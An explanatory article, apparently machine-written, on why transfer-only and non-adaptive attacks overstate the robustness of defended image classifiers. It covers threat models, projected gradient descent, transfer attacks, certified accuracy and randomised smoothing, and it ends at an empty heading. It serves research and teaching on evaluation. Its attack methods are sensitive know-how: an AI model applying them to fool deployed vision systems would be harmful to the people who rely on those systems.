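# Why transfer-only and non-adaptive attacks overstate the robustness of defended image classifiers

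## Adversarial examples, defences and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the colour values of an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed, within an allowed limit, so that the classifier mislabels it although the true label is unchanged. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness of neural networks in 2013. Since then researchers have published many attacks, which are procedures for finding adversarial examples, and many defences, which are changes to a classifier intended to reduce their number. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the defended classifier and counting the images it still labels correctly.

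Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* starts with a photograph of a cat that the network Inception v3 labels correctly. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Athalye chooses "guacamole" as the wrong label and alters the photograph in 100 small steps, changing no colour value by more than 2/255 of its range in total. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network gives "guacamole" a probability of about 99%.

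### The perturbation budget

The limit of 2/255 is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it means something only together with a way of measuring distance. An ordinary digital image stores three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is the smallest step that a stored image can register. Under the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value:

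$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 may change to anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may change by that much at once. A change of 8 is about 3% of the range, which Athalye calls "still a pretty small perturbation". Papers write the same limit as 8/255, 8 or 0.031, which confuses newcomers.

The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

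$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can trade a large change to a few values against a small change to all of them. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. Changing all 3,072 values in one of these pictures by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could not do that, but could move one colour value by half its range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Robustness under one distance therefore need not carry over to the other. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training a network against ℓ∞ changes gives it only limited protection under other measures.

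Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can be enough. A linear model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size *m*, raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε increases the sum by ε*mn*. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with *n*, which is 268,203 for the cat photograph. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), notes that whether near-linear behaviour is the full cause remains open. The arithmetic does explain why random noise of the same size seldom fools a network, since its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. An attack therefore has to calculate which inputs to raise and which to lower, and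 it can fail because it calculates them badly.

A perturbation budget can also be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves no true label to identify, so the 70% accuracy could only mean that the attack was weak.

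The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker under which a robustness claim is made. The threat model specifies what the attacker may change, know and do, as well as the attacker's goal. Athalye's attack on the cat is targeted, because only "guacamole" counts as success. Most evaluations of defences are untargeted, so any wrong label counts, which makes the attack easier and the test of the defence harder. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes are a poor match for what real attackers do. They argue that these changes are still worth studying because the definition is exact, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic definitions.

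Given a threat model, one can say exactly what robustness is. The true robust accuracy of a classifier *f* is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

Checking every allowed version of an image by brute force is infeasible. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so one image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed versions. Researchers instead run an attack and report the measured robust accuracy, which is the share of test images still classified correctly after that attack. This figure can exceed the true robust accuracy but never fall below it on the same images.

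### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search those versions is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network favours the wrong label. PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. For each value, its sign shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.
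3. Move every value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, for the ℓ∞ budget,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

where *y* is the true label, *L* the loss and Π the pulling back. For an ℓ2 budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change whenever it grows too long.

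Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A colour value that begins at 120 and always has a positive gradient goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there. A value whose gradient changes sign on the way turns round. Athalye's cat shows the accumulation: judging by the loss he prints, "guacamole" had a probability of about 1.5% at the tenth step, 56% at the twentieth and 99% at the hundredth. (He ran a targeted variant, which raises the probability of the chosen wrong label.)

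The single-step attack is the simplest case. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, and it spends the whole budget in one move:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

This single step is the worst possible change for a linear model with two classes. For a deep network, it relies on the gradient at the original image still pointing the right way at the edge of the budget. It often succeeds against undefended networks. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. The single step is a weaker test of a defended network. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for robustness kept 56.1% accuracy after the single step, but a better search reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty.

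C&W attacks, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, also use gradients, but they look for the smallest change that fools the classifier rather than the change that raises the loss most within a fixed size limit. The attacker maximises the loss minus a penalty on the size of the change, and tunes the weight of that penalty by trying different values.

### The main families of defence

**Adversarial training** changes how the network learns. At each round of training the engineer attacks the current network and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two layers:

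$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation δ, which PGD approximates, and the outer part is ordinary training of the weights θ. The protection depends on which attack is used for the inner search. Networks trained on single-step examples at the larger budgets overfitted to that narrow set of images and showed no robustness to PGD.

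**Preprocessing** leaves the classifier *f* unchanged and first applies a transformation *g* to the input, so the system computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). The transformation should change a clean image very little but disrupt a carefully computed perturbation. Purification, a more ambitious version, is meant to remove the perturbation before classification, for instance with a denoising network.

**Detection** adds a component that rejects suspicious images, so an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detection with purification. Its detectors reject images that lie far from normal data, and a "reformer" moves the remaining images back towards that data.

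A **randomised defence** transforms the image or alters the network at random each time it classifies. The same image can then produce different outputs on two runs, and a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next.

Designers often combine these defences. Each of the last three families contains a plain classifier, which an evaluator can attack while leaving the defence out. An end-to-end attack instead treats the whole system, including preprocessing and detection, as one function.

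### Access and adaptation

Papers describe attackers as "white-box" or "black-box", and the two words run together two questions with separate answers.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the target, the model under test. A white-box attacker knows its architecture, weights and defence, and can compute gradients. A query attacker can submit images and use the outputs to improve the perturbation. An attacker with neither kind of access usually computes the perturbation on another model, called a surrogate, and then applies it to the target. This is a transfer attack, and it can succeed because different networks tend to make related mistakes. Most transfer attacks are zero-query attacks, meaning that the attacker never queries the target while computing the perturbation.

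Attacks also differ in whether they were designed for the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. A non-adaptive attack is run unchanged whatever the defence, even if it can use all the model's weights. Attacks can therefore be classified by both access and adaptivity.

| Access to the target | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
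|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Ordinary PGD, with its usual loss and settings, on a defence that its designers never had in mind | A version of PGD redesigned to pass through preprocessor, detector and classifier together |
| Answers to queries | A published query attack with default settings | A query attack chosen or altered to suit the defence, for example by averaging repeated answers from a randomised classifier |
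| Neither | A perturbation from an ordinary, undefended surrogate | A perturbation from a surrogate trained with the same defence |

AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks in wide use as a standard white-box test, belongs in the top left cell for most defences.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the target, as results for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues show. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with perturbations computed on three different networks, using seven steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255 each time. Perturbations from a copy without adversarial training left 86.0% accuracy, those from a separate copy with the same adversarial training left 64.2%, and those computed on the target itself left 50.0%. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have reported a loss of just 1.3 percentage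 points. An attack that is strong on its own surrogate may still transfer poorly. With the C&W loss, perturbations computed on the target left 46.8% accuracy, while those transferred from the adversarially trained copy left 78.7%.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) provides more recent evidence for the bottom row, using 2,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16/255 and an attack designed to transfer. Its adversarially trained targets kept an average accuracy of 48.09% when the surrogates were trained normally and 13.16% when they were adversarially trained. Neither attacker queried the targets. The difference came entirely from the choice of surrogate, and an attacker who knew the defence would know to choose adversarially trained surrogates.

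The grid simplifies the differences between attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers that work without access to the target's internals. They call an attack "hybrid" if it starts from a surrogate and then refines the perturbation with queries. They also divide query attacks by whether the target returns only the winning label, scores for a few top classes or scores for all classes. Adaptation is also a matter of degree. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, observe that evaluators often reuse an attack that was adaptive for an earlier defence without considering what the new defence requires.

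More access also does not guarantee a stronger attack. White-box attackers can do anything that query attackers can, since they can ignore the weights, but a particular attack that relies on gradients may still do worse than one that ignores them. This happens under gradient masking, when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. The rows therefore rank what attackers could do, not the particular attacks that were run.

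### What the attacker may not know

A defender might withhold the model's weights, the training data, the defence's algorithm, or the random numbers the defence draws at test time. These secrets differ greatly in value to the defender.

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. They allow a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random values drawn afresh at test time meet these conditions, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. Athalye and colleagues likewise define white-box access as access to everything except the values drawn. A single fixed random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can find it by comparing an output with the expected one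 and then subtract it.

Keeping a defence's weights secret protects it less than it appears to. *MagNet* claims robustness against an attacker who knows the defence's structure, training set and training procedure but not its parameters. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the defence, computed adversarial examples on the copy and transferred them to the original, defeating it without access to its parameters.

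An unaware attacker, called "oblivious" or "zero-knowledge" in some papers, does not know that a defence is present. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this case, and regard surviving such an attacker as a bare minimum that gives no assurance against the next one. Suya and colleagues stress that many deployed systems never reveal their models, so attackers without access are the practical threat, and a company may reasonably want to know how its system fares against them. But that concerns how difficult an attack is for outsiders with given means, whereas robustness as defined above concerns how many images have an adversarial version within the budget. White-box robustness implies robustness against outsiders too, but not the reverse.

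### Why "grey-box" needs a definition every time

"Grey-box" falls between "white-box" and "black-box" and describes an attacker who knows something but not everything, though authors disagree about which part is missing. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), the grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. Zhang and colleagues also apply the term to query attacks and reserve "black-box" for transfer attacks, noting that this departs from convention. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "grey-box" for transfer attacks.

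Papers on defended classifiers use "grey-box" in two nearly opposite senses. In *MagNet*, the grey-box attacker knows the defence but not its parameters. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), an early study of preprocessing, the grey-box attacker has the classifier's weights but is unaware of the defence. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), adopts the second meaning but credits it to Meng and Chen, who used the first in *MagNet*.

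The confusion over "grey-box" is understandable, because "grey" means "in between" and two separate questions allow several positions in between. "Access to the model" is also ambiguous for a defended system, since it can mean access to the classifier alone or to both the classifier and its defence. In the terms used here, an attacker who computes a perturbation on the bare classifier *f* and sends it through a hidden preprocessor *g* is running a transfer attack, because the target is the whole system and the bare classifier is only a surrogate. Having the weights of *f* therefore does not give the attacker white-box access to *f*(*g*(*x*)). "Black-box" is also used inconsistently. Mądry and colleagues use it for perturbations computed on a copy with the target's own architecture and training method, which requires an attacker who knows a good deal about the target. *On the Limitation of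 MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses it for an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

That last paper also shows that correctly stating what the attacker knows is not enough to interpret a result. When the attacker is unaware of MagNet, the original C&W attack mostly fails against it, but an attack based on the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, succeeds. If nobody had tried the second attack, the failure of the first would have counted as evidence that MagNet was safe from attackers unaware of it. The same doubt applies to every high figure for measured robust accuracy, because an attack can fail either because the classifier is robust or because the attack was wrong for it.

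## What a failed attack shows and what a proof shows

When an attack succeeds on an image, the evaluator has an altered image in hand that the classifier gets wrong. When it fails, the evaluator has learned only about the few altered images that the attack tried, out of an enormous number of allowed ones. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this difference into a formula. They begin with the adversarial risk, which is the average loss of a classifier *f* when every image appears in its worst allowed version:

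$$\text{Risk}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network, so the evaluator substitutes an attack *A*, which returns a single altered image *A*(*x*):

$$\text{Risk}_A(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(A(x)), y)\big]$$

Uesato and colleagues call this the surrogate adversarial risk, because it stands in for the real one. The difference between the two is the classifier's obscurity to the attack:

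$$\text{Obscurity}_A(f) = \text{Risk}(f) - \text{Risk}_A(f)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is one minus the true robust accuracy, and the surrogate risk is one minus the measured robust accuracy. Obscurity is then the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy. A classifier with 20% true robust accuracy and 70% measured under one attack has an obscurity of 50 percentage points to that attack, but it may have none to another.

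### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

If a classifier labels an image correctly under every allowed perturbation, an attack limited to those perturbations cannot succeed on it. The measured share of robust images therefore cannot be smaller than the true share. Any excess consists of images that have an adversarial version the attack missed.

This argument holds for any attack, however weak, that stays inside the budget and leaves the true label unchanged. Even an attack that returned every image unaltered would give a valid upper bound, the classifier's ordinary accuracy. An attack can also do worse than that. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a published evaluation whose attack pushed the classifier away from its predicted label instead of the true label. On some images that the classifier had got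 wrong, the attack corrected the mistake.

Ordinary test accuracy is unbiased, and a larger test set brings it closer to the true value, whereas measured robust accuracy is biased upwards however many images the evaluator uses. Testing 10,000 images instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of how often this attack fails, but it does not correct the overestimate of robust accuracy.

The size of the error is unknown because finding it requires the true figure. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, note that computing the true figure is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so no known method can do it in a manageable time as networks grow. A stronger attack does give a lower bound on the error. Twenty steps of PGD left the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with 10.3 points less accuracy than the single-step attack did, so the single-step figure was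 too high by at least 10.3 points. For another defence, Zimmermann and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.32% after the original evaluation's PGD attack, 8.16% after a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, and 0.71% after a third gradient attack. Nearly all of the original 32.32% was therefore error, which a reader could not have known from that figure alone.

For small networks, the true robust accuracy can be computed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this using the fact that most networks consist of linear steps and simple switches. The usual switch, a ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. When the state of every switch is fixed, the network is linear. The method gives each switch a yes-or-no variable, then either finds a combination of states that produces a wrong label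 within the budget or proves that none exists. The search is feasible because most switches cannot change state within the budget. In one network with 4,804 switches, only about 121 could do so for an average image.

They ran this on MNIST networks of one design, testing each at the budget it was trained for, and compared the results with PGD's.

| ℓ∞ budget | Measured robust accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Excess in points |
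|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD missed images mostly when their nearest adversarial version lay close to the edge of the budget. It had full access to small networks with no preprocessor or detector, which are favourable conditions for an attack, but at the largest budget it still overstated robustness by almost ten points. On a network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training, the exact method took an average of 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5, and it reached the twenty-minute limit on many images. So Tjeng and colleagues could say only that the true robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 lay between 92.79% and 95.79%.

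### Combining attacks image by image

Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy might seem to agree that 60% of the images are robust. But they may have failed on different images. Suppose the results on 100 images look like this:

| | Attack B fails | Attack B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A fails | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Attack A succeeds | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, which leaves 25. The totals alone are compatible with anything from 20 to 60, so an evaluator who publishes only the totals has thrown the answer away. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the worst case for each image and average afterwards, as on the left of this inequality:

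$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{A}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big] \ \le\ \min_{A}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

They concede that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. This depends partly on which attacks people choose. Several variants of PGD tend to break the same images, which would leave almost nothing outside the diagonal of the table above. Combining attacks helps when they work in different ways.

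True robust accuracy depends on whether an adversarial version of each image exists, and the two attacks together have found one for 75 of the 100 images. Those 75 count even if an attacker doesn't know in advance which attack will work on which image. A white-box attacker can run both and check the results. An attacker who cannot query the target may have to pick one attack and break only 40 images.

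### A transfer attack that fails on a fragile target

Transfer attacks can leave a very large gap, and a pair of linear classifiers is enough to show why. Each takes an "image" of four values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a positive score means the correct label:

- target: 4*a* − 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* − 1
- surrogate: 4*a* + 3*b* − 2*c* + *d* − 2

Both models give the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) a score of exactly 1, so they classify it correctly with equal confidence. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.2.

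To reduce the surrogate's score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. This gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), and the surrogate's score falls from 1 to −1. The target's score stays at 1, because the changes to *a* and *d* subtract 0.8 and 0.2 while the changes to *b* and *c* add 0.6 and 0.4. But the worst perturbation for the target gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which lowers its score to −1. On a test set of such images, robust accuracy would be 100% under the transfer attack, but the true figure would be zero.

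The general rule follows in a line or two. Let the target have weights *w*ᵢ and the surrogate *v*ᵢ. The attacker moves each value by ε against the sign of *v*ᵢ, and the target's score changes by

$$-\varepsilon\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i) \;=\; -\varepsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{signs agree}}|w_i| - \sum_{\text{signs differ}}|w_i|\Big) \;=\; -\varepsilon\,(1-2D)\sum_i |w_i|$$

where *D* is the share of the target's total weight that sits on values where the two signs differ. With *D* = 0 this is the full white-box damage that Goodfellow and colleagues derived. At *D* = 0.5 the damage is nil, and beyond that the attack makes the target more confident of the right label. In the example the signs differ on *b* and *c*, which carry 5 of the target's 10 units of weight, so *D* is exactly 0.5.

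The attack's success depends on whether the surrogate's signs are right where the target's weights are large, not on the sizes of the surrogate's weights. Here the attacker must lower the target's score by more than 1 out of a possible 2, which requires *D* to be below 0.25. A surrogate with the wrong sign only on *c* (*D* = 0.2) would lower the score to −0.2 and succeed, while one with the wrong sign only on *b* (*D* = 0.3) would lower it to 0.2 and fail. The target and its adversarial examples are the same in both cases.

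*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) extends this reasoning to neural networks by treating the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of an image. The gradient then plays the part of the weights. For an ℓ2 budget, the transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\cos\varphi\;\|\nabla\ell\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2$$

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and φ the angle between the gradients of the two models. In the example the cosine is 4/30, so an ℓ2 transfer attack would do about 13% of the white-box damage. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows or the loss curves more sharply.

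This formula has two factors, and a transfer attack measures only their product. The damage may be small because the target's gradient is small, which suggests the target is robust to the extent that the linear approximation holds. It may also be small because the two gradients point in different directions, which reflects the attacker's choice of surrogate. An evaluator who reports only the accuracy under attack cannot tell these two cases apart.

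More effort on the surrogate does not fix this. A white-box attacker who takes more steps, or restarts from more random points, is at least searching the right function. A transfer attacker who does so gets closer to the perfect attack on the wrong model. As Uesato and colleagues point out, even sharing weights is no guarantee, if the target puts a preprocessor in front of them and the surrogate does not; their experiments on denoisers bear this out. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) splits the attacker's loss on the target into the loss on the surrogate and a "transferability gap". In the example, the surrogate's final score of −1 plus a gap of 2 gives the target's score of 1. (Confusingly, that paper uses "surrogate adversarial risk" for risk measured on surrogate models, whereas in the definitions above it is risk measured on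 the target with one particular attack.)

### Certificates: a bound from below

A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction on a given image. For the linear target the proof is one line. No perturbation within ε can lower the score by more than 10ε, so a score of 1 stays positive for every budget below 0.1. The share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate is its certified accuracy, and it bounds the true figure from the other side:

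$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

An image without a certificate may still be robust, since most proof methods are conservative and fail to certify many robust images. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best conservative method guaranteed less than half the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example.

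Proofs about large networks are hard because the reasoning has to follow every layer. Randomised smoothing sidesteps the problem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier *f* and build a new classifier *g* from it. To label an image, *g* adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every colour value, asks *f* for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. If *f* gives the top label with probability *p*_A and the runner-up with probability *p*_B, then *g* gives the same label for every change with an ℓ2 size below

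$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share *p* of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and *R* is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If *f* returned the top class on 99% of the noisy copies and the runner-up on the other 1%, *R* would be 1.16.

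The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits these probabilities. With two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with 90% of the noisy copies on the correct side. The centre of the copies is then 1.28 standard deviations inside the boundary. A change of size 0.5 moves the centre by one standard deviation and leaves 61% of the copies on the correct side, so the majority label stays correct. A change of size 0.64 ties the vote. Under the same change, any other base classifier with these probabilities labels at least as many copies correctly.

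The argument makes no assumption about *f* and involves no attack, so misleading gradients cannot invalidate it. Nobody knows *p*_A exactly in practice, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. On ImageNet they certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Larger radii required more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at radius 3.

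These guarantees are real, but a reader can easily take them for more than they are.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula cannot be improved, because beyond *R* some base classifier with the same probabilities gives a different label. The guaranteed region is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows changes of ℓ2 size 1.74, so the radius of 0.64 from the example covers an ℓ∞ budget of slightly less than 3/255. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, changing every colour value by 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, which the certificates at 0.5 do not cover. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on smoothing for regions of other shapes, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes certificates for the ℓ1 distance.

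This mistake is easier to make when the numbers are familiar. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of network, reports a certified accuracy of 79.78% on CIFAR-10 for its best model at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255. The standard budget is also written as 8/255, but it is an ℓ∞ budget, and the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 55 times larger to contain it. An attacker limited to this ℓ2 radius who changed one colour value by eight steps could not change any of the other 3,071.

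**Larger budgets.** A certificate at radius 0.5 is silent about 0.6. An attack that succeeds there contradicts nothing.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier *g*. The base classifier *f* may have an adversarial example right next to every image, so the guarantee doesn't protect anyone who deploys *f* alone. A deployed system can only approximate *g*, because it takes its vote from a limited number of noisy copies of the image and must abstain when the vote is close. An attacker can make it abstain often by looking for perturbations slightly inside the certified radius that make the vote close.

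Carlini and colleagues observe that these robustness proofs cover only a fixed list of test images. Each new image requires a new proof, whereas a proof about a cipher covers every message.

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise with a linear approximation of the network, instead of relying on sampling alone.

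### When a failed attack is good evidence

Most defences have no useful certificate, so the evidence about them consists of attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. One adversarial example proves that the defence fails on that image, and an attacker can refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy on 10,000 images by getting more than 4,000 of them misclassified. The attack must stay within the defender's threat model. Carlini and colleagues regard a success at a larger perturbation budget or under another distance measure as useful research but not as a break, because the defender never claimed robustness to it.

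Failed attacks do not add up to a proof of robustness, because even an attack with a thousand steps tries only about a thousand of an image's allowed versions. They can still be evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have found adversarial examples if any existed, which is often easier to judge than whether any exist.

How much a failed attack tells an evaluator depends on how often the attack finds adversarial examples that exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that an image has an adversarial version and that it has none. If the attack finds existing adversarial examples 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to about 5%. With an attack that finds them 4% of the time, the probability falls only to 49%. Running the weak attack on more images, or a similar attack on the same ones, changes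 the estimate for each image very little.

The difficulty is to learn the detection rate without knowing where the adversarial examples are. Zimmermann and colleagues solve it by planting some:

1. Keep all layers of the defended network except the last.
2. For one test image, draw random points well inside the budget and at least one point on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner points one label and the edge points another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
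4. Run the original attack, unchanged, on this modified network, which now has an adversarial example by construction.

The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Random guessing is also tried, because passing a test that random guessing can pass is not evidence of a strong attack. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack failed the test. The attack on one of these defences, which nobody had broken before, scored 0.04. The evaluators' code had let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. When this was fixed and the attack ran for 75 steps instead of 20, its score rose to 1.0, and the robust accuracy of the actual defence fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

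A good score on the test is necessary for trusting an evaluation, but it is not sufficient. Two of the thirteen evaluations passed although they were flawed. One was the evaluation that attacked the predicted label, a mistake the test cannot detect because the modified network labels every clean image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time. Natural adversarial examples may also be harder to find than planted ones. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences failed the test too. This hardly affects the breaks, because a successful attack shows that a defence is weak whether or not the attack passes the test, but it does suggest that still stronger attacks exist.

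Less demanding checks test relations that must hold between attack results. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that an attack succeeds on more images with a larger perturbation budget, that it succeeds on all of them with an unlimited budget, and that doubling the number of steps does not change the result. They also compare white-box and transfer attacks image by image. If a transferred perturbation succeeds on an image where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack missed an adversarial example. An attack can pass all of these checks and still be weak.

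Whether a transfer attack would find a weakness depends mostly on the surrogate. In the linear example, the condition is known exactly, and the attack works if the signs agree on more than three quarters of the target's weight. For a defended network, nobody knows the corresponding figure in advance, and a surrogate's success against undefended models is little guide to how it will do against a target with a different preprocessor or different training. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluator can show that perturbations from the same surrogate transfer to fragile models built like the target.

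The evidence for adversarial training is much stronger. Uesato and colleagues measured the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as 47% under a gradient attack and 51% under a gradient-free one. Only 0.2% of the images withstood the gradient attack but not the gradient-free one. They add that PGD reaches similar loss values from many random starting points and comes close to the optimum on small networks. They call their comparison "far from conclusive", but the failed attacks still count as evidence because they had a good chance of finding adversarial examples if any existed.

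## Defences tested with unaware and then aware attackers

An evaluator can attack the same defence twice, with the same images and budget, and tell only the second attacker about the defence. The difference between the two results shows how much of the measured robustness came from the first attacker's ignorance. Several researchers did this in 2017 and 2018. The clearest case is a denoiser that had just won a competition in which it faced more than a hundred attacks.

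### The NIPS 2017 competition

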